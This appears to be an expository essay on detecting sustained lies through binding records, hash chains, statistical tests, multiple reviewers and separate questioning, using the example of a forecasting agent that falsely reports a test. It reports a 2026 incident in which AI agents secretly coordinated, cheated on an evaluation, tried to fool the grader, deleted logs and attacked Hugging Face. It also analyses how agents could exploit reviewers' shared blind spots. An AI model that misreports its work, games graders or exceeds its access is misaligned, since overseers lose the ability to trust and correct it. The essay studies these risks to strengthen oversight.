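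Audits may also miss some evasion. If an employer pays part of a wage in cash and neither side reports it, the employer's report and the worker's return agree, and an auditor who compares them finds no discrepancy. The employer holds the record, but its errors are not independent of the worker it is supposed to check.

These results also suggest that the difficulty of lying depends more on having one record that meets all the conditions than on the number of records. An employee with one job faces one report of their wages, and that is enough to make understating them pointless. A second and third report of the same wages would add little, because the first leaves very little evasion to prevent. A large archive may achieve nothing if none of its records meets the conditions.

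### Two hundred articles that supported one another

Between 2012 and 2022, an editor of the Chinese Wikipedia who used the name Zhemao wrote over 200 interconnected articles about invented events in medieval Russian history. Many were about a silver mine at Kashin, a real town that never had one, and the political dealings between the princes of Tver and the dukes of Moscow. She described the mine's soil and refining processes, and illustrated another article with pictures of rare coins. Her longest article, on three uprisings that never happened, was nearly as long as a novel.

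Two hundred articles make 19,900 pairs, and any pair on a related subject could have contained a contradiction, but this did not expose her. A reader who doubted one article could find support for it in others she had written. She also used at least four other accounts, one of which claimed to belong to a doctoral student in Russian history at Peking University, to make it look as though other people supported her work. In early 2022, a veteran editor gave her an award for it.

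Yifan, a novelist, found Zhemao out. He had come across the silver mine while researching a book and liked the story, but he noticed that the corresponding articles on the Russian Wikipedia were much shorter or did not exist. A reference on medieval mining led to an article about modern automated mining. He asked Russian speakers to look up other references, and some of the pages or editions turned out not to exist. For example, she had cited a nonexistent Chinese translation of Sergey Solovyov's 29-volume history of Russia, which is a real work.

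All of these records were outside Zhemao's control, and most were older than her first article, but for ten years nobody compared them with what she wrote. Wikipedia's editors normally checked that an article cited proper sources and did not plagiarise, but not whether an obscure source supported the text. Volunteers deleted most of the articles the same month Yifan published his findings. They could do this quickly because Wikipedia keeps a history of who changed what, which an ordinary editor can't rewrite. That history had always shown what Zhemao wrote, but not whether any of it was true.

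Keeping up the deception does seem to have taken her more work over time. In her apology she said she had invented articles to fill gaps in her earlier inventions, and she quoted the saying "in order to defend a lie, you must tell more lies." But the added lies had little visible effect on her risk of exposure until one reader took an interest. Nobody knows how typical this is, because undiscovered hoaxes can't be counted.

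### Fixing a record in time

Someone can change a digital file without leaving a trace, which makes it less reliable as a binding record. *How to time-stamp a digital document* (Haber and Stornetta, 1991) proposed a remedy based on hash functions, which turn a file of any length into a short string of characters, typically 64. The same file always produces the same string, and with a good hash function nobody can feasibly find a second file that produces it.

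Suppose the retailer's software calculates a hash after each step of the forecasting task, using the new log entry and the previous hash:

*h*ᵢ = *H*(*h*ᵢ₋₁, entry *i*)

Here *H* is the hash function and *h*ᵢ is the hash after step *i*. If someone later adds the missing test to entry 3, *h*₃ changes, and so does every later hash up to *h*₄₀, because each hash depends on the one before it.

Linking the entries does not by itself make them hard to alter. Anyone who controls the whole log can change entry 3 and recalculate the 38 hashes from *h*₃ to *h*₄₀ in a fraction of a second. The result is a valid chain with no sign of the change. Even with a million entries, a computer can do this easily.

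The retailer can detect the alteration if it has kept a copy of the original *h*₄₀ somewhere the agent can't reach. It recalculates the chain from the log, compares the final hash with its copy and sees that they differ. It doesn't need a second copy of the log, and the hash is 64 characters long however long the log is. A single hash shows only that something changed, so the retailer would also have to keep some of the earlier hashes to find out roughly where.

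Haber and Stornetta wanted to make back-dating infeasible even for a customer who colludes with the time-stamping service. In one of their schemes, the service links each customer's document to those of the customers before and after, so that a doubter can ask those customers for their certificates. The company Surety began using the idea commercially in 1995, and Decentralized Thoughts' *The first blockchain or how to time-stamp a digital document* (2020) includes photographs of Surety's current hash in the *New York Times*. A forger who wanted to back-date a document covered by that hash would have to replace the newspaper in every library. Haber and Stornetta state in *Cryptographically Secure Digital Time-Stamping to Support Trust Management* that the security of such a scheme depends partly on certain hash values being reliably available.

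The outside copy protects the log only once the retailer has made that copy. If the retailer's software sends out one hash at the end of the task, anyone who controls the log can rewrite it during the 37 steps after step 3. Sending a hash after every step removes that opportunity and takes very little extra work.

A hash also fixes an entry's contents whether or not they are true. If the agent falsely reports at step 3 that the average error was 4 per cent, that claim is timestamped like any other. The record is still useful to the retailer, because the agent can't change the figure unnoticed if it later finds that 6 per cent would have been easier to defend. Every later lie has to be consistent with the claims already on record.

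### Many small distortions

Some lies are too small to detect from any single record. Suppose the agent makes forecasts for *n* shops and reports an accuracy score for each. The standard deviation measures how much honest scores vary by chance. The agent inflates each score by 0.1 standard deviations, which is too little for anyone to notice in one shop's score.

Over many shops, the inflation accumulates faster than chance can hide it. It always goes in the same direction, so it adds 0.1*n* standard deviations to the total. The chance variations partly cancel out, and if they are independent, the total varies by only √*n* standard deviations. A reviewer who knows what honest scores average can divide the excess in the total by its normal variation. The expected value of this test statistic is

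0.1*n* / √*n* = 0.1√*n*

which is 1 for 100 shops and 5 for 2,500. Suppose the reviewer investigates whenever the statistic is above 2, which happens to an honest agent about 2 per cent of the time.

| Number of results | Expected test statistic if each is inflated by 0.1 | Chance of an investigation | Total inflation that keeps the expected statistic at 2 | The same, per result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
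| 100 | 1 | 16% | 20 | 0.2 |
| 400 | 2 | 50% | 40 | 0.1 |
| 2,500 | 5 | 99.9% | 100 | 0.04 |
| 10,000 | 10 | Almost certain | 200 | 0.02 |

A liar who wants to keep the same chance of escaping detection can let the total distortion grow only in proportion to √*n*, where *n* is the number of results. With a hundred times as many results, the liar can distort them ten times as much in total, but only a tenth as much each. This constrains a liar who needs every result to look better, but hardly affects one who needs a single false result, because inflating one score out of 2,500 by two standard deviations raises the test statistic by only 0.04.

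The calculation depends on the reviewer knowing the honest average. If the reviewer estimates it from 100 honest results, the estimate is uncertain by 0.1 standard deviations, and the expected statistic stays below 1 however many inflated results accumulate. If the reviewer assumes an average that is 0.1 standard deviations too low, an honest agent's statistic will reach about 5 after 2,500 results. Random variation also averages out less than the formula assumes when scores rise and fall together, as they might if a hot summer upsets forecasts in every shop.

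Randomised clinical trials are unusual in that statisticians can work out what honest data should look like. Chance decides which patients receive the drug, so any difference between the groups in average age or weight before treatment is due to chance and follows a known distribution. In 2012 John Carlisle, a British anaesthetist, used this fact to examine 168 trials by the Japanese anaesthesiologist Yoshitaka Fujii. Carlisle's method looks for trials whose groups are more alike or more different than chance would make them (Retraction Watch, 2017).

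Two groups with nearly the same average weight are unremarkable in one trial, but oddities recurred across Fujii's trials. A later analysis compared 158 of his trials with 329 by other authors and found a probability of less than 1 in 10¹⁶ that the two sets would differ so much by chance. According to Retraction Watch, Carlisle's work led to the discovery that much of Fujii's research was fraudulent.

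The same method is far weaker on single trials. When Carlisle applied it to 5,087 trials in eight journals, a threshold of 1 in 10,000 flagged only 8 of the 72 already retracted, seven of them Fujii's. It also flagged 82 of the other 5,015. Some of those may be fraudulent, but honest mistakes and designs that deliberately balance the groups can produce the same pattern. Even for Fujii, the numbers depend on details of the method. After a correction to the 2012 calculation, 12 of his trials had a probability below 1 in 100,000, down from 24.

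Fujii's tables had been in print for years before 2012. In a letter published in 2000, Peter Kranke and two colleagues questioned his data, calling them "incredibly nice". Journals retracted most of his papers only after Carlisle had calculated how unlikely the data were.

A reviewer can sometimes check reported averages without a statistical baseline. The GRIM test, which Nick Brown and James Heathers published in 2017, needs only arithmetic. If 25 people each rate a product with a whole number from 1 to 7, the total is a whole number, so the average must be a multiple of 1/25, or 0.04. An average of 3.48 is therefore possible, but 3.51 is not. Someone who makes up an average with two decimal places has about one chance in four of picking a possible value. Someone who makes up four such averages has about one chance in 256 that all of them are possible.

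Brown and Heathers could apply the test to 71 of the 260 psychology articles they examined. Of these 71, 36 contained at least one impossible average, and 16 contained several. Most of these cases are probably carelessness, because typing errors and unreported missing answers also produce impossible averages. Brown and Heathers obtained the data for nine articles and found at least one reporting error in each.

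The GRIM test becomes less useful as samples grow. With 50 people, half of all two-decimal averages are possible, and from 100 people upward all of them are. The test can catch someone who invents only the average, but a liar who invents all the ratings and calculates their average will pass at any sample size.

### Rationing the answers

If a reviewer knows how often each answer should be true, it can also enforce that frequency in advance. Jackson and Sonnenschein (2007) worked out the theory in *Overcoming Incentive Constraints by Linking Decisions*. For example, a committee member has a reason to call every vote vital if strong feelings carry extra weight. If the rules let the member call only half of the votes vital, calling a trivial one vital leaves one fewer claim for a vote that matters, so the member does best by using the claims where they are true.

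The retailer could do something similar with a hundred forecasts. If it knows from experience that about 70 per cent of such forecasts are reliable, it could require the agent to label exactly 70 as reliable and 30 as doubtful. The agent then can't call them all reliable, and if it labels a doubtful forecast as reliable, it has to label a reliable one as doubtful.

An honest agent will sometimes have to mislabel forecasts too, because the true number won't always be exactly 70. If the forecasts are independent, the true number will differ from the quota by about 4 on average. With 10,000 forecasts and a quota of 7,000, the average difference will be about 37, which is less than 0.4 per cent of the total. Jackson and Sonnenschein prove that, as the number of independent and otherwise identical decisions grows, such a quota can bring the outcome as close as desired to what truthful reports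 would produce. The result covers decision rules that are efficient, meaning that no other rule would make everyone involved better off.

Under the quota, each false "reliable" label uses up one that a good forecast should have had. This does little to deter an agent that cares much more about one forecast than about the rest, because it would willingly mark a good forecast as unreliable to hide the problem with the one it cares about. An agent that gains equally from every "reliable" label gains nothing by misplacing them, but it has no particular reason to place them correctly either. And if the retailer is wrong about the 70 per cent, the quota itself produces false reports.

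### Seventy thousand messages

An incident in July 2026 left an unusually detailed record of AI agents trying to deceive a reviewer. OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skills when agents that should have been isolated from one another began to communicate on an improvised message board. Many of them then attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Two members of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and a researcher from Redwood Research later spent six days at OpenAI studying the incident. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) lists about 1,200 agents on the board, about 700 that joined the attack, and over 70,000 messages and files.

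OpenAI had several chances to find out earlier. The dates below come from the accounts that OpenAI, METR and Hugging Face have published.

| Date in 2026 | What people saw or did |
|---|---|
| Late May | A team at OpenAI saw an agent using an earlier message board |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raised an alert, and responders traced it to a test in which agents were using a board |
| 5 July | After a second alert, OpenAI took the affected system offline |
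| 8 July | Agents started the main board, a day after testing resumed |
| 11–13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face, which detected them |
| 16 July | Hugging Face disclosed the attack without knowing whose agents were responsible |
| 19–20 July | OpenAI noticed suspicious activity, connected it with the attack and copied the board |
| 29 July | The outside investigators began work |

The July messages met several of the conditions for a binding record. The agents wrote them before anyone asked for an explanation, and the board was on a system that OpenAI hosted. But OpenAI did not copy the board until a week after the attack had ended. A record also cannot stop anything unless its reader understands it and is willing to act on it, and people had seen the earlier boards without drawing the right conclusion. In June, on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop, and in early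 July incident-response leaders did not realise how significant the messages between agents were. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) quotes the company's admission that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response."

Hugging Face discovered the attack from its own records. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), a language model was sorting through the company's security data, and several signals taken together revealed the intrusion. The company then used AI agents to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of the usual days.

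Investigators learned a great deal once they read the records. METR's investigators chose 100 messages at random and searched the agents' transcripts, which included their written reasoning, for the action that posted each one. From this they estimated that the agents in their collection had written well over 95 per cent of the relevant messages. They could also reconstruct who started the board, who gave which tasks to whom, and why most agents joined the attack. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes a passage in which Hugging Face describes matching about 17,600 actions from the agents' logs with logs from its own platform. This cross-check is particularly strong because the agents would have had to alter records in two places to defeat it.

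Some agents tried to delete logs on their own machines, but the transcripts METR read were stored elsewhere, and METR found no case of an agent successfully editing one afterwards. About 7 per cent of the transcripts contained false entries that agents had produced as they worked. The ones METR found were all small, obvious tests, but it could not rule out subtler ones. The board was less secure because agents had administrator access to the system it ran on by 19 July, and OpenAI didn't copy it until 20 July. METR thinks it unlikely that agents changed the messages in any important way but can't rule it out. If someone outside had held a hash of the board from 13 July, the investigators could have checked in minutes whether anything up to that date had been changed.

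The records were hard to read because there were so many of them. The investigators used roughly $400,000 worth of computing credits to analyse about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of words or word fragments long. They relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. The model made mistakes that the investigators did not notice for some time, and it often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about. In one case it described an action without making clear that the action was malicious and deceptive. The investigators found no sign that the model had lied to them but were not confident that they would have noticed.

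Within hours of starting the board, the agents had worked out the answers to their test by a method the rules forbade. OpenAI was not using a grader that read transcripts, so they could have submitted those answers and received full marks. But they believed an automated grader would read their transcripts and disqualify them, so they tried to make the transcripts look legitimate. METR believes that attempts to fool or tamper with the grading made up most of the board's activity from the evening of 9 July until the attack on Hugging Face, which many agents joined hoping to learn how the grader worked.

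The effort the agents put into sustaining a lie therefore depended on how closely they expected someone to read the record, but their risk of exposure depended on the scrutiny it actually received. A retailer that merely tells its agent that somebody reads the logs might discourage it from lying about a skipped test, but might also lead it to put a great deal of work into the lie, as OpenAI did by accident.

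## What additional reviewers add, and when they add little

If one person misses the forecasting agent's lie about the skipped test, the retailer can ask more people, or more AI models, to review the report. Suppose each reviewer independently catches the lie with probability *p*. All *V* of them miss it with probability (1 − *p*)^*V*, so at least one catches it with probability

1 − (1 − *p*)^*V*

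If *p* is 0.2, one reviewer catches the lie 20 per cent of the time, five catch it 67 per cent of the time and ten 89 per cent. Each new reviewer helps only when all the earlier ones missed the lie, so the second adds 16 percentage points and the tenth adds less than 3. The chance that the lie survives still falls by a fifth with each reviewer, and after thirty it is about 1 in 800.

### Lies that every reviewer misses

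The formula overstates what extra reviewers add if they all miss the same lies. Suppose 30 per cent of lies leave no trace in the summary the reviewers read, and each reviewer catches any other lie with probability 0.2. One reviewer then catches 14 per cent of all lies (0.7 × 0.2). The table compares reviewers like these with independent reviewers who also catch 14 per cent each.

| Reviewers | Lies caught, with the shared blind spot | Lies caught, if reviewers are independent |
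|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14% | 14% |
| 2 | 25% | 26% |
| 5 | 47% | 53% |
| 10 | 62% | 78% |
| 20 | 69% | 95% |
| 50 | 70% | Over 99.9% |

With the blind spot, no number of reviewers would catch more than 70 per cent of the lies. A retailer that tried out only two reviewers would hardly notice its effect. To measure the blind spot, the retailer would have to plant lies in reports, send them to many reviewers and count the lies that nobody found. Even with ten reviewers, that count would overstate the blind spot, because they would miss about 38 per cent of the lies: the 30 per cent in the blind spot and another 8 per cent that they could have caught.

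The blind spot also limits how much a clean review can reassure the retailer. Suppose one report in ten contains a lie and reviewers never object to an honest report. If twenty independent reviewers pass a report, the chance that it contains a lie drops from 10 per cent to about 0.5 per cent. If the reviewers share the blind spot, the chance drops only to 3.3 per cent, and adding more reviewers cannot bring it below 3.2 per cent.

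A milder version of the problem arises when some lies are harder for every reviewer to catch. If each reviewer has a 26 per cent chance of catching each lie in one half and a 2 per cent chance for each lie in the other half, the average is still 14 per cent, but ten reviewers catch only 57 per cent of the lies. Enough reviewers would catch almost every lie, but the retailer would need about 100 to catch 93 per cent.

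These figures also assume that the agent doesn't choose its lies to evade the reviewers. An agent that knew what the reviewers couldn't see would lie only about that, and they would catch none of its lies.

A reviewer with different access can catch lies that more reviewers of the same sort would miss. Suppose the retailer adds one person who reads the command log and independently catches half of all lies, including half of those that the summary hides. This person and the ten who read the summary would together catch 81 per cent of lies.

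### How many mistakes AI reviewers share

Companies can add AI reviewers cheaply, but models from different developers may share blind spots. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined multiple-choice answers from two public leaderboards. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time on one leaderboard (71 models) and 42 per cent of the time on the other (349 models). Random choice among the wrong answers would give 33 and 13 per cent, respectively. Models from the same company agreed more often, but so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies and had different architectures.

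Kim and colleagues also simulated a job market in which up to 20 firms each used a different model to rank the same applicants and interviewed the top quarter. With 20 firms and independent rankings, only about 0.3 per cent of applicants would get no interviews. In the simulation, about 20 per cent got none. Some of them may have been unsuitable, so the figure doesn't measure only shared mistakes. But the result has the same form as the blind spot in the table, in that one group is missed however many models are added.

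Similarity between models also affects how they judge one another. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) measured similarity by how much more often two models agree than expected from their accuracy alone. They had nine models judge the written answers of 39 models without seeing the correct solutions. One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, marked as correct 71 per cent of a smaller Qwen model's answers and 67 per cent of Llama-3.1-70B's, although Llama did better on a multiple-choice version of the test. All nine judges gave higher marks to models that resembled them, even after Goel and colleagues controlled for accuracy.

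They also compared 130 models and found that the more capable ones made more similar mistakes. Their evidence comes from multiple-choice questions and doesn't establish what causes the pattern, and the mistakes were presumably unintentional. A reviewer that resembles the forecasting agent won't necessarily believe that the agent ran the test, but it may find the same invented error figures plausible.

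Two models can agree on a wrong answer more often than chance without being wrong on the same questions more often than chance. For catching lies, what matters is how often reviewers fail on the same case. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured this for nine models from seven families. The models had to decide whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. Kohli converted the average correlation between their errors, *ρ*, into an effective number of independent judges:

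*n*(effective) = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*ρ*)

where *k* is the actual number of judges. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.391, this gives about 2.2. As *k* grows, the result approaches 1/*ρ*, so no number of judges with the same average correlation could count for more than about 2.6. A majority vote of all nine was right 72.0 per cent of the time, and the best single model was right 71.8 per cent of the time.

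Newer models share even more of their errors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked models which of two responses was better and compared their choices with trusted labels. Ten judges, made from five small open-weight models with two prompts each, were equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were right about 92 per cent of the time on average, but the correlation between their errors was 0.56, so the three were equivalent to only 1.4 independent judges. They made errors together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would.

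The effective number of reviewers measures how precise the average of their votes is, not the chance that at least one of them notices a lie. The average correlation between reviewers can be low even when they share a serious blind spot. In the example with the 30 per cent blind spot, the correlation between two reviewers' misses is only 0.07 and ten reviewers count for about six, but together they can never catch more than 70 per cent of the lies.

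The effective number can also make a panel look worse than it is. Kohli's judges were wrong about 32 per cent of the time on average, but all nine were wrong on only 5.1 per cent of the items. At least one judge was right on the other 95 per cent, though sometimes by luck, since there were only three possible answers. A retailer that investigated every objection could benefit from a single dissenter whom a majority vote would ignore, if it could afford to investigate the mistaken objections too. Even so, nine independent judges would all have been wrong on fewer than one item in 1,000.

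Mixing strong and weak models can reduce the overlap. Hossain and colleagues found a correlation of 0.07 between the errors of frontier models and those of small open-weight ones. Adding five small models to six frontier models raised the effective number from 1.9 to 3.8. But the mixed panel's majority vote was right 91.5 per cent of the time, compared with 93.3 per cent for the three best models alone. The weaker models are probably more useful for raising objections than for outvoting the stronger ones.

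None of these experiments had models look for deliberate lies, so they don't show how often AI reviewers would miss the same false accounts. They do show that a formula that assumes reviewers err independently is a poor guide to how much a panel of them will catch.

### Telling every reviewer the same story

More reviewers can also make a lie harder to keep up because they ask more questions, but this effect soon fades if the agent can reread its earlier answers. Suppose there are fifty questions that a sensible reviewer might ask about the test, and each reviewer asks five at random. After *V* reviewers, the expected number of different questions is 50(1 − 0.9^*V*). The first ten reviewers make the agent invent about 33 answers, and the next thirty only about 17 more. When a question repeats, the agent looks up what it said before, so the work of keeping up the lie grows more slowly than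 the number of reviewers and almost stops growing once they run out of new questions.

### Questioning accomplices separately

Reviewers can make lying much harder by questioning several accomplices who can't communicate. Investigators do this with human suspects, and the next section describes experiments on pairs of liars. The retailer could do something similar by starting two copies of the agent from its state when it submitted its report and questioning each copy separately.

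Both copies know that the reported error was 4 per cent, because it is in their shared transcript. But suppose the agent never invented monthly errors, and the retailer asks each copy which month had the largest one. If the copies choose at random among twelve months, they agree one time in twelve. For *k* copies and *q* unprepared questions, each with *m* equally plausible answers, the chance that all the copies agree on everything is

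1 / *m*^((*k* − 1)*q*)

Two copies that separately invented answers to three questions, each with twelve equally plausible answers, would agree on all three only about once in 1,728 attempts. Honest copies could agree by reading the answers from the results file.

This calculation underestimates the liar's chances, because copies of a model don't choose at random. Two copies may both say December because it is a busy month for shops. The similarity that Kim and colleagues found between different models makes them worse reviewers, but it would help accomplices give matching answers. Copies of a single model are probably far more alike. If two accomplices agree on each unprepared question with probability 0.6, they get through ten questions without a contradiction about 0.6 per cent of the time, but with probability 0.95 they do so about 60 per cent of the time.

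Contradictions between separate interviews also go unnoticed unless someone compares the transcripts. Suppose ten reviewers each question a different copy. If each reads only their own transcript and finds it coherent, all ten may approve a story that has ten different versions. If they work in teams of two and compare transcripts only within their team, they cover five of the 45 possible pairs. One person with all the transcripts can check all 45 pairs at once by listing the ten answers to a question such as "which month was worst?" and seeing whether they match.

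### Two provers in separate rooms

Computer scientists have studied a formal version of separate questioning since 1988, when Michael Ben-Or, Shafi Goldwasser, Joe Kilian and Avi Wigderson introduced multi-prover interactive proofs. In these proofs, a verifier with limited computing time questions two or more provers that try to convince it of a claim. The provers have unlimited computing power and may lie. They can agree on a strategy beforehand but can't communicate once the questions start. Ben-Or and colleagues compared this to checking the joint alibi of two suspects in separate rooms.

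For example, suppose two provers claim to have coloured a map with three colours so that no neighbouring countries match. The map has 100 borders, and no such colouring exists. The verifier picks a border at random and asks the first prover for the colours of the countries on either side. It asks the second prover for the colour of one of those two countries, also picked at random. The provers pass if the first prover's two colours differ and the second prover's answer matches the first's.

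A single liar who heard both questions would always pass, by making up two different colours for whatever border came up and then repeating one of them. But the second prover hears only the name of a country. If it always gives the same colour for the same country, its answers form one fixed colouring of the whole map, and at least one border in that colouring must have the same colour on both sides. When the verifier picks that border, the first prover must name two different colours, so it contradicts the second prover about at least one of the countries. The verifier therefore catches the provers in each round with probability at least 1/100 × 1/2, or 1 in 200. Choosing colours at random doesn't improve the provers' chances. After 1,000 rounds, the verifier has caught them with probability at least 99.3 per cent.

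The verifier in this example needs to hear only three colours per round, however large the map is, although a larger map requires more rounds. László Babai, Lance Fortnow and Carsten Lund later proved, much more generally, that a verifier with two provers can check claims whose full written proofs would be exponentially longer than anything it has time to read. Computer scientists believe, but have not proved, that the class of claims it can check with one prover is smaller.

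Separating the provers stops them from adjusting their story to fit the questions, much as a binding record does. But the provers in the map example fail only because they have no consistent lie to tell, whereas the forecasting agent has a huge number. If it invented its table of monthly errors before the retailer made the copies, both copies could answer from that table and agree every time.

It can also be hard to keep AI agents apart, as the improvised message board in OpenAI's hacking tests showed.

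### When accomplices talk

An accomplice can also reveal a lie without anyone asking. Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, modelled how this risk grows with the number of people who know a secret. He assumed that each of *N* people has a small probability *p* of leaking it in any year, deliberately or by accident, and that a single leak exposes the conspiracy. The chance of at least one leak in a year is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*, which is the formula for independent reviewers again. Grimes used this as the yearly rate of exposure, so that the probability of exposure within *t* years is

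*L* = 1 − exp(−*t*[1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*])

He set *p* at about 4 in a million. With 500 people, the probability of exposure is about 0.2 per cent per year and about 5 per cent over 25 years. At the same 5 per cent risk, roughly 1,250 people could keep a secret for ten years, or 125 people for a century. For groups of this size, only the product of people and years matters, so twice as many people can keep a secret for half as long. The expected number of leaks grows linearly with the number of people. It would grow combinatorially only if every pair of accomplices added a new risk, for instance because someone was comparing their stories.

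The formula never gives a time to 95 per cent exposure below about three years, even for a billion people, because the chance of a leak in one year can't exceed 1. Grimes (2021), in *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories*, used the same formula with weeks instead of years and found that a conspiracy of 2.1 million telecoms employees would reach 95 per cent exposure in 20 weeks. With years as the unit, the result for the same group is about three years. Using *pN* as the rate would avoid this problem and would barely change the result for 500 people.

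A more serious error concerned groups whose size changes over time. Grimes had put the current number of conspirators into a formula that assumes a constant rate. For a secret known to 5,000 people, whose number halves every ten years, his original graph showed the probability of exposure rising to 12 per cent after 14 years and then falling, which would mean that an exposed secret could become secret again. *Basic mathematical flaw in the methods section* (nmrqip, 2016), a reader comment on the paper, pointed out that a cumulative probability can't fall.

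Grimes (2016), in *Correction*, replaced the product of time and current rate with the sum of the rates over the whole period:

*L* = 1 − exp(−∫₀ᵗ [1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*(*s*)] d*s*)

With the error corrected, the probability of exposure in the example keeps rising towards about 30 per cent. The error had made shrinking conspiracies look safer than the model implies, but it didn't affect the figures for groups of constant size.

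The data are a bigger weakness than the mathematics. Grimes estimated *p* from three scandals, assuming for each that the probability of exposure had reached at least 50% by the time it came out.

| Scandal | People, according to Grimes | Years until exposure | Leaks per million people per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM, an internet surveillance programme of the US National Security Agency (NSA) | 30,000 | 6 | 4.1 |
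| Tuskegee study, which withheld treatment from Black men with syphilis | 6,700 | 25 | 4.2 |
| Unsound forensic work at the FBI | 500 | 6 | 245 |

He used the lowest figure, to favour the conspirators. The highest figure raises the chance that 500 people are exposed within 25 years from about 5 per cent to about 94 per cent.

Hagen (2022), in *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?*, objects that all three cases are conspiracies that somebody exposed, and nobody can count the ones that stayed secret. This could bias the estimate a great deal. Suppose someone studies 100 similar conspiracies over 25 years. Ten are exposed after ten years each, and the other ninety stay secret throughout. There are then ten exposures in 2,350 years of secrecy. A researcher who knew only about the ten would count ten exposures in 100 years and overestimate the rate by a factor of more than 20. Grimes acknowledged the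 possible bias but thought his other assumptions were cautious enough to outweigh it.

Grimes's main cautious assumption was to count everyone at an institution as a conspirator. If only 300 of the NSA's 30,000 employees knew about PRISM, the leak rate per person was about a hundred times higher than in the table. But he counted whole institutions again when he applied the model, treating all 411,000 people who worked for NASA in 1965 as participants in a supposedly faked moon landing. His formula then gives a 95 per cent chance of exposure within 3.7 years. Hagen suggests perhaps only a few hundred people would have been in a position to reveal a hoax. With 300 people and the same *p*, the formula gives a 5 per cent chance of exposure within about 42 years.

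Hagen also disputes that one leak is enough. A leak, like a stored record, exposes a lie only if someone takes it seriously. Other insiders had described NSA surveillance before Edward Snowden did, with little effect, and Snowden succeeded because he had proof. The Tuskegee researchers published their work in medical journals throughout the study, and Peter Buxtun tried repeatedly to draw attention to it before he succeeded.

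Hagen's argument from the Tuskegee deception is weaker. He dates the deception from 1932, which makes it 40 years long instead of 25, and argues that a secret of that size lasting so long proves Grimes's analysis invalid. But under Grimes's own figures, 6,700 people have about a one-in-three chance of keeping a secret for 40 years, so this one case doesn't refute the model. It is still a good reason not to dismiss every old allegation that a few thousand people kept a secret.

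The assumption that participants leak independently is particularly doubtful for copies of an AI model. Employees differ in their consciences, grudges and carelessness, but copies may all respond to the same situation in the same way. Suppose there is a 90 per cent chance that no copy of a given model would ever reveal a certain lie, and a 10 per cent chance that each copy would independently reveal it with probability 0.01. A hundred copies would then expose the lie about 6 per cent of the time, and a million copies about 10 per cent of the time.

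## What experiments on people show about long and repeated lies

People usually take slightly longer to lie than to tell the truth, but psychologists have found little sign that a lie gets harder to keep up with repetition. A liar who has had time to prepare is about as consistent across interviews as an honest person. Liars do much worse when the interviewer has evidence they don't know about, and often worse when a question surprises them.

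### How long one lie takes

In the Sheffield Lie Test, a computer shows a yes-or-no question such as "Did you drink water?" and uses a colour to signal whether the participant should lie or answer truthfully. It then times the answer. *Lying Takes Time* (Suchotzki, Verschuere and colleagues, 2017) combined 114 studies, with 3,307 participants, that used this test or one of three similar kinds. Lies took an average of 115 milliseconds longer than truthful answers. The gap ranged from 49 milliseconds in tests where people deny recognising something to 180 in the Sheffield Lie Test.

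The standardised effect, *d*, is the average extra time divided by how much the extra time varies between people. It was 1.26, or 1.05 after correcting for unpublished studies that found little effect. If the extra times follow a bell curve, a *d* of 1.05 means that about 85 per cent of people are slower when they lie, though the delay is tiny.

The effect was smaller in studies that urged participants to lie as convincingly as possible. In another 17 studies, the experimenters explained the test or how to beat it, and *d* fell to 0.13, which could be due to chance. Some of these participants were deliberately slowing down their truthful answers, so the smaller effect doesn't necessarily mean that lying had become easier for them.

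Suchotzki and colleagues also checked whether the number of questions mattered, which is the closest their data come to a test of length. They detected no effect. Each extra 100 questions went with a rise in *d* of 0.03, with a margin of error from a fall of 0.04 to a rise of 0.10. But the answers in these tests don't form a story, so someone who lies about drinking water doesn't have to remember that lie when the next question is about a newspaper. The experiments therefore measure the effort of producing a lie and hardly measure the effort of sustaining one.

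*Telling Lies*, a study of why lies take longer than truthful answers, gives two main reasons. The liar has to suppress the truth and then choose one lie from many possible ones. A liar who repeats an old answer has already made that choice, so repeating it should take less effort.

In ordinary conversation, the delay is hard to detect. Two earlier meta-analyses (statistical summaries of many studies) covered interviews and found effects of only 0.02 and 0.13. Suchotzki and colleagues attribute these small effects to poor measurement, since many of the researchers used stopwatches and timed only a few answers. A third meta-analysis, by Sporer and Schwandt (2006), found that liars hesitated slightly longer, but the difference was not statistically significant when they had time to prepare.

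*Taxing the Brain to Uncover Lying?* (2018), another meta-analysis, found that giving people something else to think about narrowed the gap slightly, because it slowed down truthful answers. If AI models are similar, Carlsmith's proposal to put them under time pressure could hamper honest work as much as deception.

### What practice changes

*Learning to Lie* (Van Bockstaele, Verschuere and colleagues, 2012) tested whether lying gets easier with practice. In the study, 42 students took the Sheffield Lie Test, with 72 questions about what they had done that day. During training, one group lied on 75 per cent of the questions that called for a truth or a lie, a control group on 50 per cent and a third group on 25 per cent. The difference came from half of the questions, which the 75 per cent group always answered with a lie, about six times each. On the other half, all groups lied and told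 the truth equally often throughout.

| Extra time for lies, in milliseconds | Before training | During training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent liars, other questions | 222 | 53 | 180 |
| Control group, other questions | 148 | 145 | 171 |
| Frequent liars, practised questions | 111 | No truths to compare | 24 |
| Control group, practised questions | 226 | Not analysed | 131 |

While they were lying often, the frequent liars became almost as quick at lying as at telling the truth, even on questions they sometimes answered truthfully. This advantage had mostly disappeared by the final test, minutes later. Van Bockstaele and colleagues conclude that practice had a lasting effect only on the practised questions.

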